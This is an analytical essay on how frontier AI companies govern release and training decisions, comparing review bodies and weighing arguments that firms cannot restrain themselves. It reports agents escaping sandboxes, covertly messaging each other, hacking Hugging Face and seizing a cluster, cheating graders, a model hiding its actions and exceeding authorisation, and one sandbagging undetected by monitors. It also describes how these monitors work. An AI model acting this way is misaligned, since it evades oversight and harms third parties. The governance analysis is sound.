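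Anthropic gives more of the authority to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. In the first version of its policy, in 2023, the company promised to appoint one, as GovAI notes, and it has kept the position since. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models based on the company's risk assessments, oversees how staff carry out the policy, checks that the work has enough resources and interprets unclear rules.

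Under Anthropic's published procedure, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision together, but there is no rule for what happens if they disagree. The officer has a veto only if both must consent. If the chief executive can overrule the officer, the role is that of a senior adviser with unusually good access to the evidence.

According to AI Productivity, the officer at the time of the October 2024 update was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. A chief executive would find a co-founder hard to ignore or dismiss. But a co-founder also has a large stake in the company's success, and a chief science officer has reason to want its research to move quickly.

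The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of a decision only after it is made, but they also see internal criticism of it, so a staff member's objection reaches the directors even if the executives reject it.

In one situation, however, the executives need approval first. Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own are creating a high risk across the industry, but want to proceed because rivals already offer similar models and its own would add little to the danger. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This is the clearest approval power at any of the companies, and it applies where commercial pressure is likely to be strongest. Its weakness is that the officer, whose duties include interpreting the policy, may decide what counts as a "major role".

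In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report without first persuading the chief executive. The company selects the reviewers, but the trust must now approve them.

Internal deployment gets less scrutiny in advance. The risk reports cover internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human direction. But the reports come out only every three to six months. If the company starts using such a model between reports, staff may have been using it for months before the next report explains how the company made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

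Anthropic also has a procedure for employees who think the company has broken its policy. For example, an engineer who notices that a team has switched off monitoring that the last risk report described as permanent can report this, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The company must investigate, correct any breach it confirms and keep a record. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company rejects, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. Anthropic promises to protect anyone who makes a report from retaliation. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

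This protects an employee who sees a broken rule, but it does less for one who thinks the company is about to make a reckless decision while following every rule. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a forum where staff can share concerns and suggest safety improvements, but employees can only give advice there.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

All twelve policies that METR surveyed in December 2025 had some provision for accountability, but the other leading developers described theirs in less detail.

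Google DeepMind required a corporate governance body to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the general release of a model with dangerous capabilities. As written, this rule gives the body more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has. The February 2025 framework listed three such bodies as examples: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg; DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council; and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Google did not disclose which of them would decide on a given model, whether a senior executive could overrule them, or whether any of them had ever refused approval.

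At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates made the final decision. The framework identified the officers only as those responsible for AI governance. Stelling and colleagues scored Microsoft 25% on having a dedicated risk officer, because it mentioned a related role without describing it in detail. The median developer scored zero, and Anthropic scored 75%.

Meta's framework left release decisions to a leadership team, which could approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta also promised to stop developing any model that reached the critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. The framework did not list the team's members or describe how they would settle a disagreement.

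xAI planned to make individual "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, but named no committee that had to approve a release. METR found conditions in its policy for halting a release but none for halting development. Even the thresholds and procedures were ones that xAI "may utilize".

The table compares the arrangements. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic reflect their latest rules, and the other four reflect those of 2025.

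| Company and body | Advises or decides | Reports to | Internal deployment or only release | Publishes its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Advises | Chief executive or delegate | Release, some agents used only internally, and development of Critical models | OpenAI publishes test results and its reasons for release, but does not promise to publish the group's advice |
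| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions and can request delays; the board can reverse them | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Safety practices across the company | No; proceedings are confidential |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Decides with the chief executive | Superior not specified; board and trust receive the decisions | Both, though it may review internal deployment afterwards | Redacted risk reports, without the internal criticism |
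| Google DeepMind: safety and responsibility councils | Approve | Not disclosed | Release and some large-scale internal use | Safety reports on models, but not the councils' deliberations |
| Microsoft: executive officers | Decide | Subject to board oversight and internal audit | Mainly release | Information on tests and risk level, but not the officers' deliberations |
| Meta: leadership team | Decides | Not disclosed | Release, and development at the critical threshold | Not the team's deliberations |
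| xAI: risk owners | Manage risks; no approving body named | Not disclosed | Release; internal use unclear | xAI promised test results, but released Grok 4 without the usual document |

Internal deployment is the least settled part of these arrangements, and OpenAI's rules for it cover overlapping but different cases. The *Preparedness Framework* covers agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance in capability. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, covers internal use "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. For Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation before internal use, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "blocking". This is close to what supporters of advance rules want, because the default is to wait until the model has passed.

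### Who appoints the reviewers and who has the final say

In most of these arrangements, management chooses the reviewers and makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group and can reject its advice. Anthropic's officer is an employee who decides jointly with the chief executive. At Microsoft and Meta, executives make the decision themselves. OpenAI's board committee is the main exception because none of its members works for management, but it depends on management for much of its information.

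That dependence could matter if the Safety Advisory Group found Astra's safeguards inadequate and the chief executive released the model anyway. The *Preparedness Framework* would not explicitly require him to tell the board committee that he had rejected the advice. The committee could ask for the group's recommendation, but it would have to know there was a reason to. Anthropic's directors would receive the objections automatically, though usually after the decision.

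Defenders of these arrangements reply that someone accountable must decide. Safety reviewers study what could go wrong, but a release also has benefits, and waiting has drawbacks. Astra, for example, can help defenders find flaws in their software before attackers do. A chief executive has to weigh all of this and answers to a board that can dismiss him. A committee of employees with a veto would have great power over the company without being answerable for its overall results, and its members could each blame the others for a bad decision.

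A company may also need to restrict a released model within hours if it turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI's rules let the company's leaders act even when a committee is divided, and they include a fast-track procedure for urgent risks.

These are good reasons to have one person in charge, but they don't explain why that person should also appoint the reviewers. The board could appoint them and still leave the decision to the chief executive. Speed also matters mainly for stopping a model. A company could let its chief executive halt a model alone but require the board's consent to release one over the reviewers' objection. Anthropic already requires outside consent when it relies on comparisons with its rivals, so a rule like this is possible.

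The accountability argument also holds only if the people who can hold a chief executive to account learn what he did. A board has to know about an override before it can question him about it, and the public can't judge a committee that won't disclose whether it has ever intervened.

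## The case that a company cannot restrain itself from within

Where a chief executive appoints the reviewers and can overrule them, sceptics doubt that better rules would help. They think the pressures on a frontier developer would gradually weaken any rule its own leaders can change, and some think safety teams make matters worse. Their four arguments concern money, dependence, reputation and rivals. Each implies something different about how companies behave, so the evidence could refute one without refuting the others.

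### The money lost by waiting

*Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), an essay by Hermle on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that only the largest technology companies and a few big investors can pay to train a frontier model. They would be imprudent, and might breach their duty to their own shareholders, if they spent billions on a model that the developer might then withhold for the public's sake. So they back developers that seem determined to make a profit, and other developers will lose their computing power to these rivals.

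Hermle sees three ways for a company to escape a structure meant to restrain it. Its leaders can argue that profit is necessary for safety, because a poor company can't attract researchers or buy computing power. Executives and investors can change the structure. Or the staff and computing power can move elsewhere. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and Microsoft, the company's main investor, offered to hire him and the staff who wanted to follow. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not use it without risking most of the company.

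Employees who own shares also lose money if a delay hurts the company. The sums can be large, and few people would risk as much as Daniel Kokotajlo did. Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, was prepared to forfeit shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth rather than sign a promise not to criticise the company.

The argument holds even if no one is unusually greedy. Suppose that delaying a model would cost a developer $300 million, and that releasing it now carries a 5% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so society gains from the delay. But if lawsuits and lost customers would make the company pay for only a fifth of the damage, its own expected loss is $100 million, and it does better by releasing the model now.

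The best reply is that a risk group can stop a launch without asking anyone to act against the company's interests. In the same invented example, if courts made the company pay for four-fifths of the damage, its expected loss would be $400 million, and even a company that cared only about profit would wait. The expected loss would also rise to $400 million, with no change in the law, if the group's tests showed that the chance of an accident was 20% rather than 5%. Hermle accepts part of this argument. He writes that safe and reliable AI is often the best product to sell, and expects trouble mainly when being first is worth a great deal.

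The reply is weakest for the worst accidents. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a disaster that did a hundred times that much damage would cost it no more than one that did just enough to bankrupt it.

A counterexample to the incentive argument would be a developer that gave up a large sum to prevent a harm that would fall mostly on other people, without pressure from a court, regulator or scandal, and still kept its investors. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports a possible counterexample: OpenAI shelved a launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests. But OpenAI was already under pressure over the Hugging Face break-in.

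### Reviewers who depend on managers

Economists call it capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The risk seems greater inside a company, where managers control the risk reviewers' pay, promotion and access to data.

Hermle expects employees to practise "anticipatory obedience", avoiding conflict to protect their salaries, shares, reputations and future influence. The wish to keep influence is the most troublesome of these motives because it tempts people who care about safety. A reviewer may give way on one launch to keep managers' trust for a more dangerous one, but if she reasons this way every time, she never uses the influence she is protecting.

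A group can also become more compliant without anyone in it changing their mind. If the most worried people leave first, those who stay will raise fewer objections. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained, and that the others had been "individually giving up".

Resignations continued in 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February. Those who left included Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, who wrote in a letter that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, Sharma did not specify why he was leaving. His letter is evidence of pressure, but it doesn't identify a decision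 that anyone could check.

Outsiders also know too little to tell whether OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, reported in early October, was ordinary discipline or punishment for dissent. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that an investigation had confirmed this. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist until July, thought it had disclosed too little. According to *A Resignation Letter from an OpenAI Veteran* (2026), by the Chinese technology site ifanr, he agreed that safety researchers should not be free to reveal any technical secret they like, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a drastic step.

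An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, accepts much of this diagnosis but recommends safety units that report to the board and that the chief executive does not directly control. The units would be modeled on independent government agencies, whose officials have some protection from the politicians they might displease. On this view, capture results from particular reporting lines, which a company can change. The arrangement depends on the board, though, and the article notes that almost half of OpenAI's AI safety researchers left after the company replaced its original directors.

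Reviewers also depend less on their employer than most employees do, because other organisations want to hire them. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR, and Zoë Hitzig from OpenAI to Anthropic. Someone who can find similar work within a month risks less by annoying a manager, although leaving may still mean giving up shares.

The capture argument would be weaker if a reviewer who delivered an unwelcome verdict on an important launch later won promotion or a larger budget. It would also be weaker if internal reviewers' risk estimates matched those of external evaluators who had seen the same evidence, since captured reviewers should give consistently lower estimates.

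### Whether safety-minded people should work at these companies

The arguments about money and capture imply that internal risk groups achieve little. Remmelt Ellen went further in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), arguing that the expected effect of a technical safety researcher joining DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic was negative. One of his reasons was that safety researchers can't catch up, because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. He also argued that techniques for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can inspire others to develop those abilities.

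In a complaint to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and runs a job board, Ellen wrote that companies could use alignment research to look safety-conscious, which would help them avoid stricter rules and attract talented idealists. A safety team might then speed up development even if all its research was sound. He also objected that the board's AI safety listings included jobs in IT support and general software engineering. The charity removed one of the jobs he had flagged but kept most of them.

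Hermle shares the worry about reputation, that elaborate corporate structures persuade the public and politicians that someone is already dealing with the problem. But he disagrees with Ellen about technical research. Both men observe that making a model more predictable and more responsive to instructions also makes it a better product. Ellen concludes that the researchers are helping to build the technology they fear, while Hermle concludes that companies will go on paying for such research, so people who care about safety can usefully do it.

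Benjamin Hilton replied for 80,000 Hours that the charity disagreed and that such a job could be the best career step for some people. Others on the forum gave more specific reasons. Safety staff find out what the companies are doing and can use that knowledge later. Engineers may take the dangers more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone who is worried. Employees can also blow the whistle on reckless behaviour, or at least leave a written record of their concerns, which outsiders can't do. Another commenter compared the more than $600 billion a year going into AI with the less than $0.2 billion going into AI safety. On those rough figures, doubling the safety effort is far easier than noticeably reducing the rest.

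Ellen called whistleblowing the crux. He would have some hope that employees' presence did more good than harm if they exposed existing bad practices, such as the use of copyrighted and personal data without permission. But he didn't see when they would ever resist if they only talked to colleagues about distant catastrophes. He warned them not to wait for a clear sign of extinction risk, because by then it would be too late.

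Since then, several insiders have spoken out, mostly as they left. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Sizov's *OpenAI safety employee resigns, saying the company's culture is "broken"* (2026), an article in Ukrainian, reports that this led to a wider debate, during which Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out a plan for more cautious development. That supports the view that insiders can persuade people, although the order of events doesn't prove that Coxon caused the plan. It also fits part of Ellen's view, since Coxon had his greatest public effect by leaving, but he could speak with authority about the two companies only because he had worked at both.

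People with similar aims have made opposite choices about whether to work inside an AI company. Allan Dafoe joined Google DeepMind because he expected to have more influence there. Miles Brundage left OpenAI, partly because he expected to be more effective outside. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that he didn't think the company's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, the leaders already accepted the warning and carried on anyway, which weakens the idea that insiders mainly need to persuade them.

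A separate Lawfare article treats resignations as warnings, because someone who thinks AI is deadly serious must have a strong reason to leave the place where they could do most about it. The article also considers less alarming explanations, such as the company having discovered that it would never build a system dangerous enough to need the team. A person can give this warning only once, and resigning removes a critic from the next launch review.

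If Ellen is right about reputation, companies with prominent safety teams should face milder rules than they otherwise would. However, California and the European Union built on the companies' own safety frameworks when they wrote binding laws. Hermle anticipated this in 2024 and thought it would produce weaker laws than starting afresh, because the companies would have set the terms of the debate. So it matters whether the laws require anything burdensome that the companies were not already doing.

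### Rivals that don't stop

If a risk group persuades its company to halt a dangerous model, another company that is building a similar one may release it anyway, perhaps a few months later and with less care. The halt would then have protected nobody and reduced the more careful company's influence. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI (Fortune, 2025), called this kind of race a risky gamble.

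The race argument is powerful inside a company because it gives executives a safety reason to overrule a reviewer. They can believe that staying ahead of a reckless rival protects the public, which is easier to defend than overruling the reviewer to earn more money. Anthropic has used a version of the argument to justify changing its policy.

The strength of the race argument depends on how long the delay is compared with the company's lead. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival can wait two months and still lead by four, but a developer two weeks ahead would fall behind. The strength also depends on what is delayed. A company that holds back a release loses sales, but it can keep training new models and using them in its own research. A company that stops training gives up more of its technical position, so the race argument is a better reason for refusing to halt a training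 run than for refusing to postpone a launch.

The argument also assumes that rivals will carry on whatever the first company does. Each company may prefer to race even if the others slow down, in which case no company's restraint will change that. Or each may be willing to slow down if it could be sure that the rest would too, but have no way to check on them. Constantin reported in October 2026 that Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down and that Altman had backed the plan. This points to the second possibility, although executives can easily endorse a slowdown that may never happen. The pledge on safety measures that AI leaders signed with President Trump that week was not binding.

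An internal risk group can't negotiate with a rival. It could still make an agreement easier by recording what its company has tested and paused, in a form that external evaluators can check.

The best test of the race argument is what rivals do after one company delays a release. The argument gains support if they quickly release something equally dangerous with weaker safeguards, and loses support if they also hold back or if customers wait. It is also less believable when it comes from a company that is well ahead of its rivals.

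### David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

In October 2026 the sceptics gained support from David Robinson, a former member of OpenAI's safety team. He had led the team's transparency work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). In three and a half years at the company, he had helped draft its *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. In his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published by The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026).

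Robinson objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". A company can tolerate such failures while its models are weak. Robinson argued that the failures grow with the models' abilities, and that after a bad enough failure there might be no chance to try again.

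He gave the Hugging Face break-in and a later failure as examples. In the later one, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. ifanr reports that the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically as OpenAI had intended. Staff stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to *OpenAI's Veteran of Twelve Reigns Resigns in Protest*, by the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan.

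Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, which have layers of backup and plan slowly enough that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. The value of backup depends on whether the layers can fail together. If a company has three safeguards that each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail at once only one time in a thousand. But if a single wrong setting can switch off all three, together they are no more reliable than the person who enters the setting. Robinson pointed out that Anthropic had turned off its own safeguards through a configuration error.

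He also wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of safety in aviation, nuclear power or the financial system. Constantin reported that he wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." He also wanted new alignment research before anyone builds much more capable systems, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it is being watched.

Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices but rushed from one launch to the next and lacked the habits of a mature safety industry. A company could fix some of that by hiring different people and slowing down. But according to Xinzhiyuan, Robinson concluded that the push for change would have to come from outside. Matias (2026), who knows Robinson, took his resignation to mean that he had judged the problem "too endemic to solve from the inside".

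OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. A spokesperson told Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. These measures address the failures Robinson described, but they did not include hiring people from older safety industries.

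Many online commenters attacked Robinson's motives. ifanr reports that some wanted people who resign for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. Others answered that only people with money can afford to speak. Disclosure would be reasonable, but Robinson's wealth has little bearing on whether the automatic shutdown worked. If he still owns shares, a warning that damaged OpenAI would also cost him money.

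A more serious weakness of the comparison with nuclear power is that AI developers lack the long record of accidents that taught nuclear engineers which failures to plan for. Reactor experience would help a company design backups and shutdown procedures, but it wouldn't reveal how a new model might deceive its monitors. Nuclear plants and airlines also answer to regulators who can stop them from operating. Their safety record is therefore poor evidence that a company can restrain itself, though it fits Robinson's view that the pressure has to come from outside.

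His criticism of OpenAI would be much weaker if the company hired people with this experience and let them delay launches without waiting for a regulator or another scandal. The next time a model got past a restriction, the automatic shutdown would also have to stop the run before anyone had to intervene.

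## Have internal reviewers stopped costly releases or training runs?

If Robinson is right that change has to come from outside, a company's own reviewers will rarely have stopped anything valuable. The earliest clear cases involved modest sums. Reuters reported in September 2021 that Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help it decide whom to lend to, because reviewers feared the system would repeat biases about race and gender. Google had also blocked new features for reading people's emotions, Microsoft had restricted software that imitates voices, and IBM had refused a client's request for an advanced facial recognition system. Panels of executives and other leaders made these decisions, so the outcomes can be traced to internal groups unusually directly. But a company can turn down one client or one feature without falling behind its rivals.

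Two Google engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had built a chatbot by 2020 and wanted the public to use it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had refused, at least once on the grounds that the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Safety may not have been the only reason, because Google also had a search business to protect from a program that made things up. Both engineers left in 2021 and founded their own chatbot company. The delay proved expensive because OpenAI released ChatGPT first, in November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks.

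### The attack on Hugging Face

The decisions of 2026 involved much larger sums. At OpenAI, they began with research models that the company never planned to release. It began training several of them with reinforcement learning in May and June, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In many training tasks, OpenAI meant each agent (a copy of the model working on its own task) to have no contact with the internet or other agents. But agents could install software through an internal service called Artifactory, and on May 12 one left a note there asking others for a missing file. Agents then began using the service as a message board, and two weeks after the first note, one found a way to reach the internet through it.

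On July 4 the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, unintentionally wiping the message board, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. By July 8 the agents had internet access again and a new board. They found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online and used them, along with previously unknown flaws in the platform's software, to run commands on dozens of its servers. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on July 19, and the company disclosed its role two days later.

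The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks that involve attacking software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already obtained the answer by cheating. They carried on because they had read online that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's own version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

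In late May, about seven weeks before the July 19 alert, a team inside OpenAI saw one agent using the message board and others reaching the internet. This discovery did not stop the training or the tests. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the board existed or how much the agents were communicating.

After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the model most responsible and later deactivated it, according to Fortune (2026). It also halted research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use the internet, then checked them one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28, almost six weeks after the alert. The company said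 the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

These pauses changed OpenAI's plans and were expensive, but they are weak evidence that reviewers can constrain a company. OpenAI's software had just broken into another company (California later sued over the break-in), and almost any management would have stopped to find out why. OpenAI had kept going in May, when only its own staff had seen the warning signs, which also suggests that the break-in prompted the pauses. Reviewers may have had more say over how long the pause lasted. OpenAI held back its largest run until it had more evidence that its models were aligned, which is the kind of condition a risk group would set, but the company did not say who set it.

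### The Astra slowdown

Astra was not involved in the attack, so its slowdown is a better test. On August 7, after several days of evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the company's safety framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios said this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

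The slowdown overlapped with the response to the attack. Earlier that week, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", so some of the delay would have happened whatever the tests of Astra found.

But part of it followed from the tests alone. After the attack, OpenAI required new monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. Software inspects the model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. After August 7, OpenAI extended this monitoring to every use of Astra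 with tools. It also required its strictest isolation for all work on Astra and paused any work that did not meet that requirement. Many of those workloads were still paused on August 18.

These measures meet most of the four-part test. OpenAI changed how it developed a flagship model because of an assessment under a rule it had written in advance, and the change required substantial extra computing power and time. Astra came out 27 days after the August 7 statement, but OpenAI had not announced an earlier date, so outsiders can't tell how much the measures delayed the release.

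It is also unclear who decided on the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety. OpenAI did not publish the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so the evidence links the slowdown more firmly to the safety framework than to any particular group.

### What had changed when Astra came out

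By September 3 OpenAI had changed both Astra and the terms of its sale. Astra refused more requests for help with cyberattacks than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it no longer attacked the planted targets that Sol had attacked. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 tasks of the kind its own programmers give to AI agents, and Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. The company extended its monitoring to customers who use Astra with tools, which it said took significant computing power, and warned that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

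OpenAI also gave the model to a small set of organisations first, and paying ChatGPT customers waited a few days. It restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. This restriction is some of the better evidence that a review changed what the company sold, because many security firms would pay for those abilities and most of the people the limits protect are not OpenAI's customers.

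One safety result had got worse, however. Developers monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra was better than Sol at controlling that text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI called the decline serious, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company would need to strengthen its monitoring. OpenAI released Astra anyway. It had a case for doing so, because testers had instructed the model to evade the monitors, and in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The finding led to a public warning and more research, but there is no sign that it delayed the launch.

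### The September training pause

Six days after the release, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, promised that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) presented this as an existing requirement of the *Preparedness Framework*.

OpenAI soon had to act on the promise. On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches web addresses to computers, and used it to reach a public chatbot outside the company. This was the failure Robinson later cited, in which staff took two and a half hours to stop the run. The monitoring system had raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers had stepped in three minutes later, according to a summary of OpenAI's technical report in the Beijing News.

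On September 25, the day it published that report, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) described two of the incidents. In one, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, although they collected only public information. In the other, agents took public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. Within hours, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models, along with evaluations and any use of the models with tools. The company said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed.

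OpenAI's monitors caught an incident that the company considered less severe than the July attack. But the pause came five days after the alert and only hours after the public learned what had happened. Investigators may have needed those five days to understand the escape and connect it with the other incidents, or managers may have acted because they expected wide press coverage. The dates fit both explanations, and OpenAI did not say in its statement who had recommended the pause.

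### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day, citing an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that the company could have announced the model the next day at its developer conference.

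GPT-6.1 was expected to be much better than GPT-6 at working without human help, but it was also more persistent, which caused problems. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that it did worse than GPT-6 on two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and GPT-6.1 sometimes used outside services and took extra actions without asking. The other measured whether it reported its actions accurately, and it sometimes hid what it had or hadn't done. An agent with both faults that was asked to draft a reply to an angry customer might send the reply and then report that it had only saved a draft.

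OpenAI shelved its newest model, which Jain said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Beaumont (2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*) attributed the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had voiced.

This is the strongest public case of 2026. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 after setting a launch month, and its head of safety systems cited internal tests as the reason. That shows a change of plan and links it to reviewers, but the cost is harder to measure. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, between about two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out, and it could sell GPT-6 in the meantime. If GPT-6.2 replaced GPT-6.1, the company lost several weeks of selling a better model than GPT-6. If it had always planned to release GPT-6.2 in November, it lost a product that would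 soon have been out of date. Either loss could be large for a company of OpenAI's size, but both are much smaller than the loss from abandoning a line of models.

Jain explained the decision, but the public accounts do not establish whether she made it, whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, or whether Altman had to be persuaded. The disputed changes to the Preparedness team in July make this harder to work out. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called it "great news" that companies would stop a release over safety tests. But he added that outsiders needed a way to determine how the company had reached its decision.

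OpenAI also did not say what standard the model had to meet. Its *Preparedness Framework* is mainly about dangerous abilities, whereas GPT-6.1 failed on honesty and obedience. The two are connected, because OpenAI treats unauthorised actions by a model as one of two ways a system like Astra could cause severe cyber harm. The framework may therefore have required the company to hold GPT-6.1 back. Alternatively, staff may have judged the model unacceptable on grounds that no published rule covers. That would support relying on capable reviewers whom managers trust more than it would support relying on written thresholds.

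### Whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard

GPT-6.2's release implies that OpenAI thought it had fixed the problems or made them small enough to accept. To check this, an outsider would need both models' scores on the same two evaluations and the passing score. The September accounts gave neither GPT-6.1's scores nor the passing score.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on what the company calls "blocker deception", so OpenAI looked for at least one kind of dishonesty. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both versions of GPT-6.2 Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and rated the stronger version High in its ability to improve AI systems. These headline ratings measure what a model could do, and a model could be honest or mislead its users whatever its ratings.

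If GPT-6.2 clearly passed the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed, the reviewers improved the model as well as delaying its release. If OpenAI instead changed the tests or released a model with similar scores under a new name, the reviewers only delayed the release.

### Anthropic's Mythos models and delayed training

Anthropic restricted its Mythos models for the same reason OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber abilities. It used Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing, and in June it released a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios at the time that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) noted that OpenAI's phased release of Astra followed a similar pattern.

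The Mythos restrictions probably cost Anthropic a lot of sales, and they mostly benefited people who use vulnerable software. But they are weaker evidence that internal reviewers stopped a release, because the company never announced a plan for an unrestricted release that reviewers could have overturned, and a product manager rather than a reviewer explained the decision.

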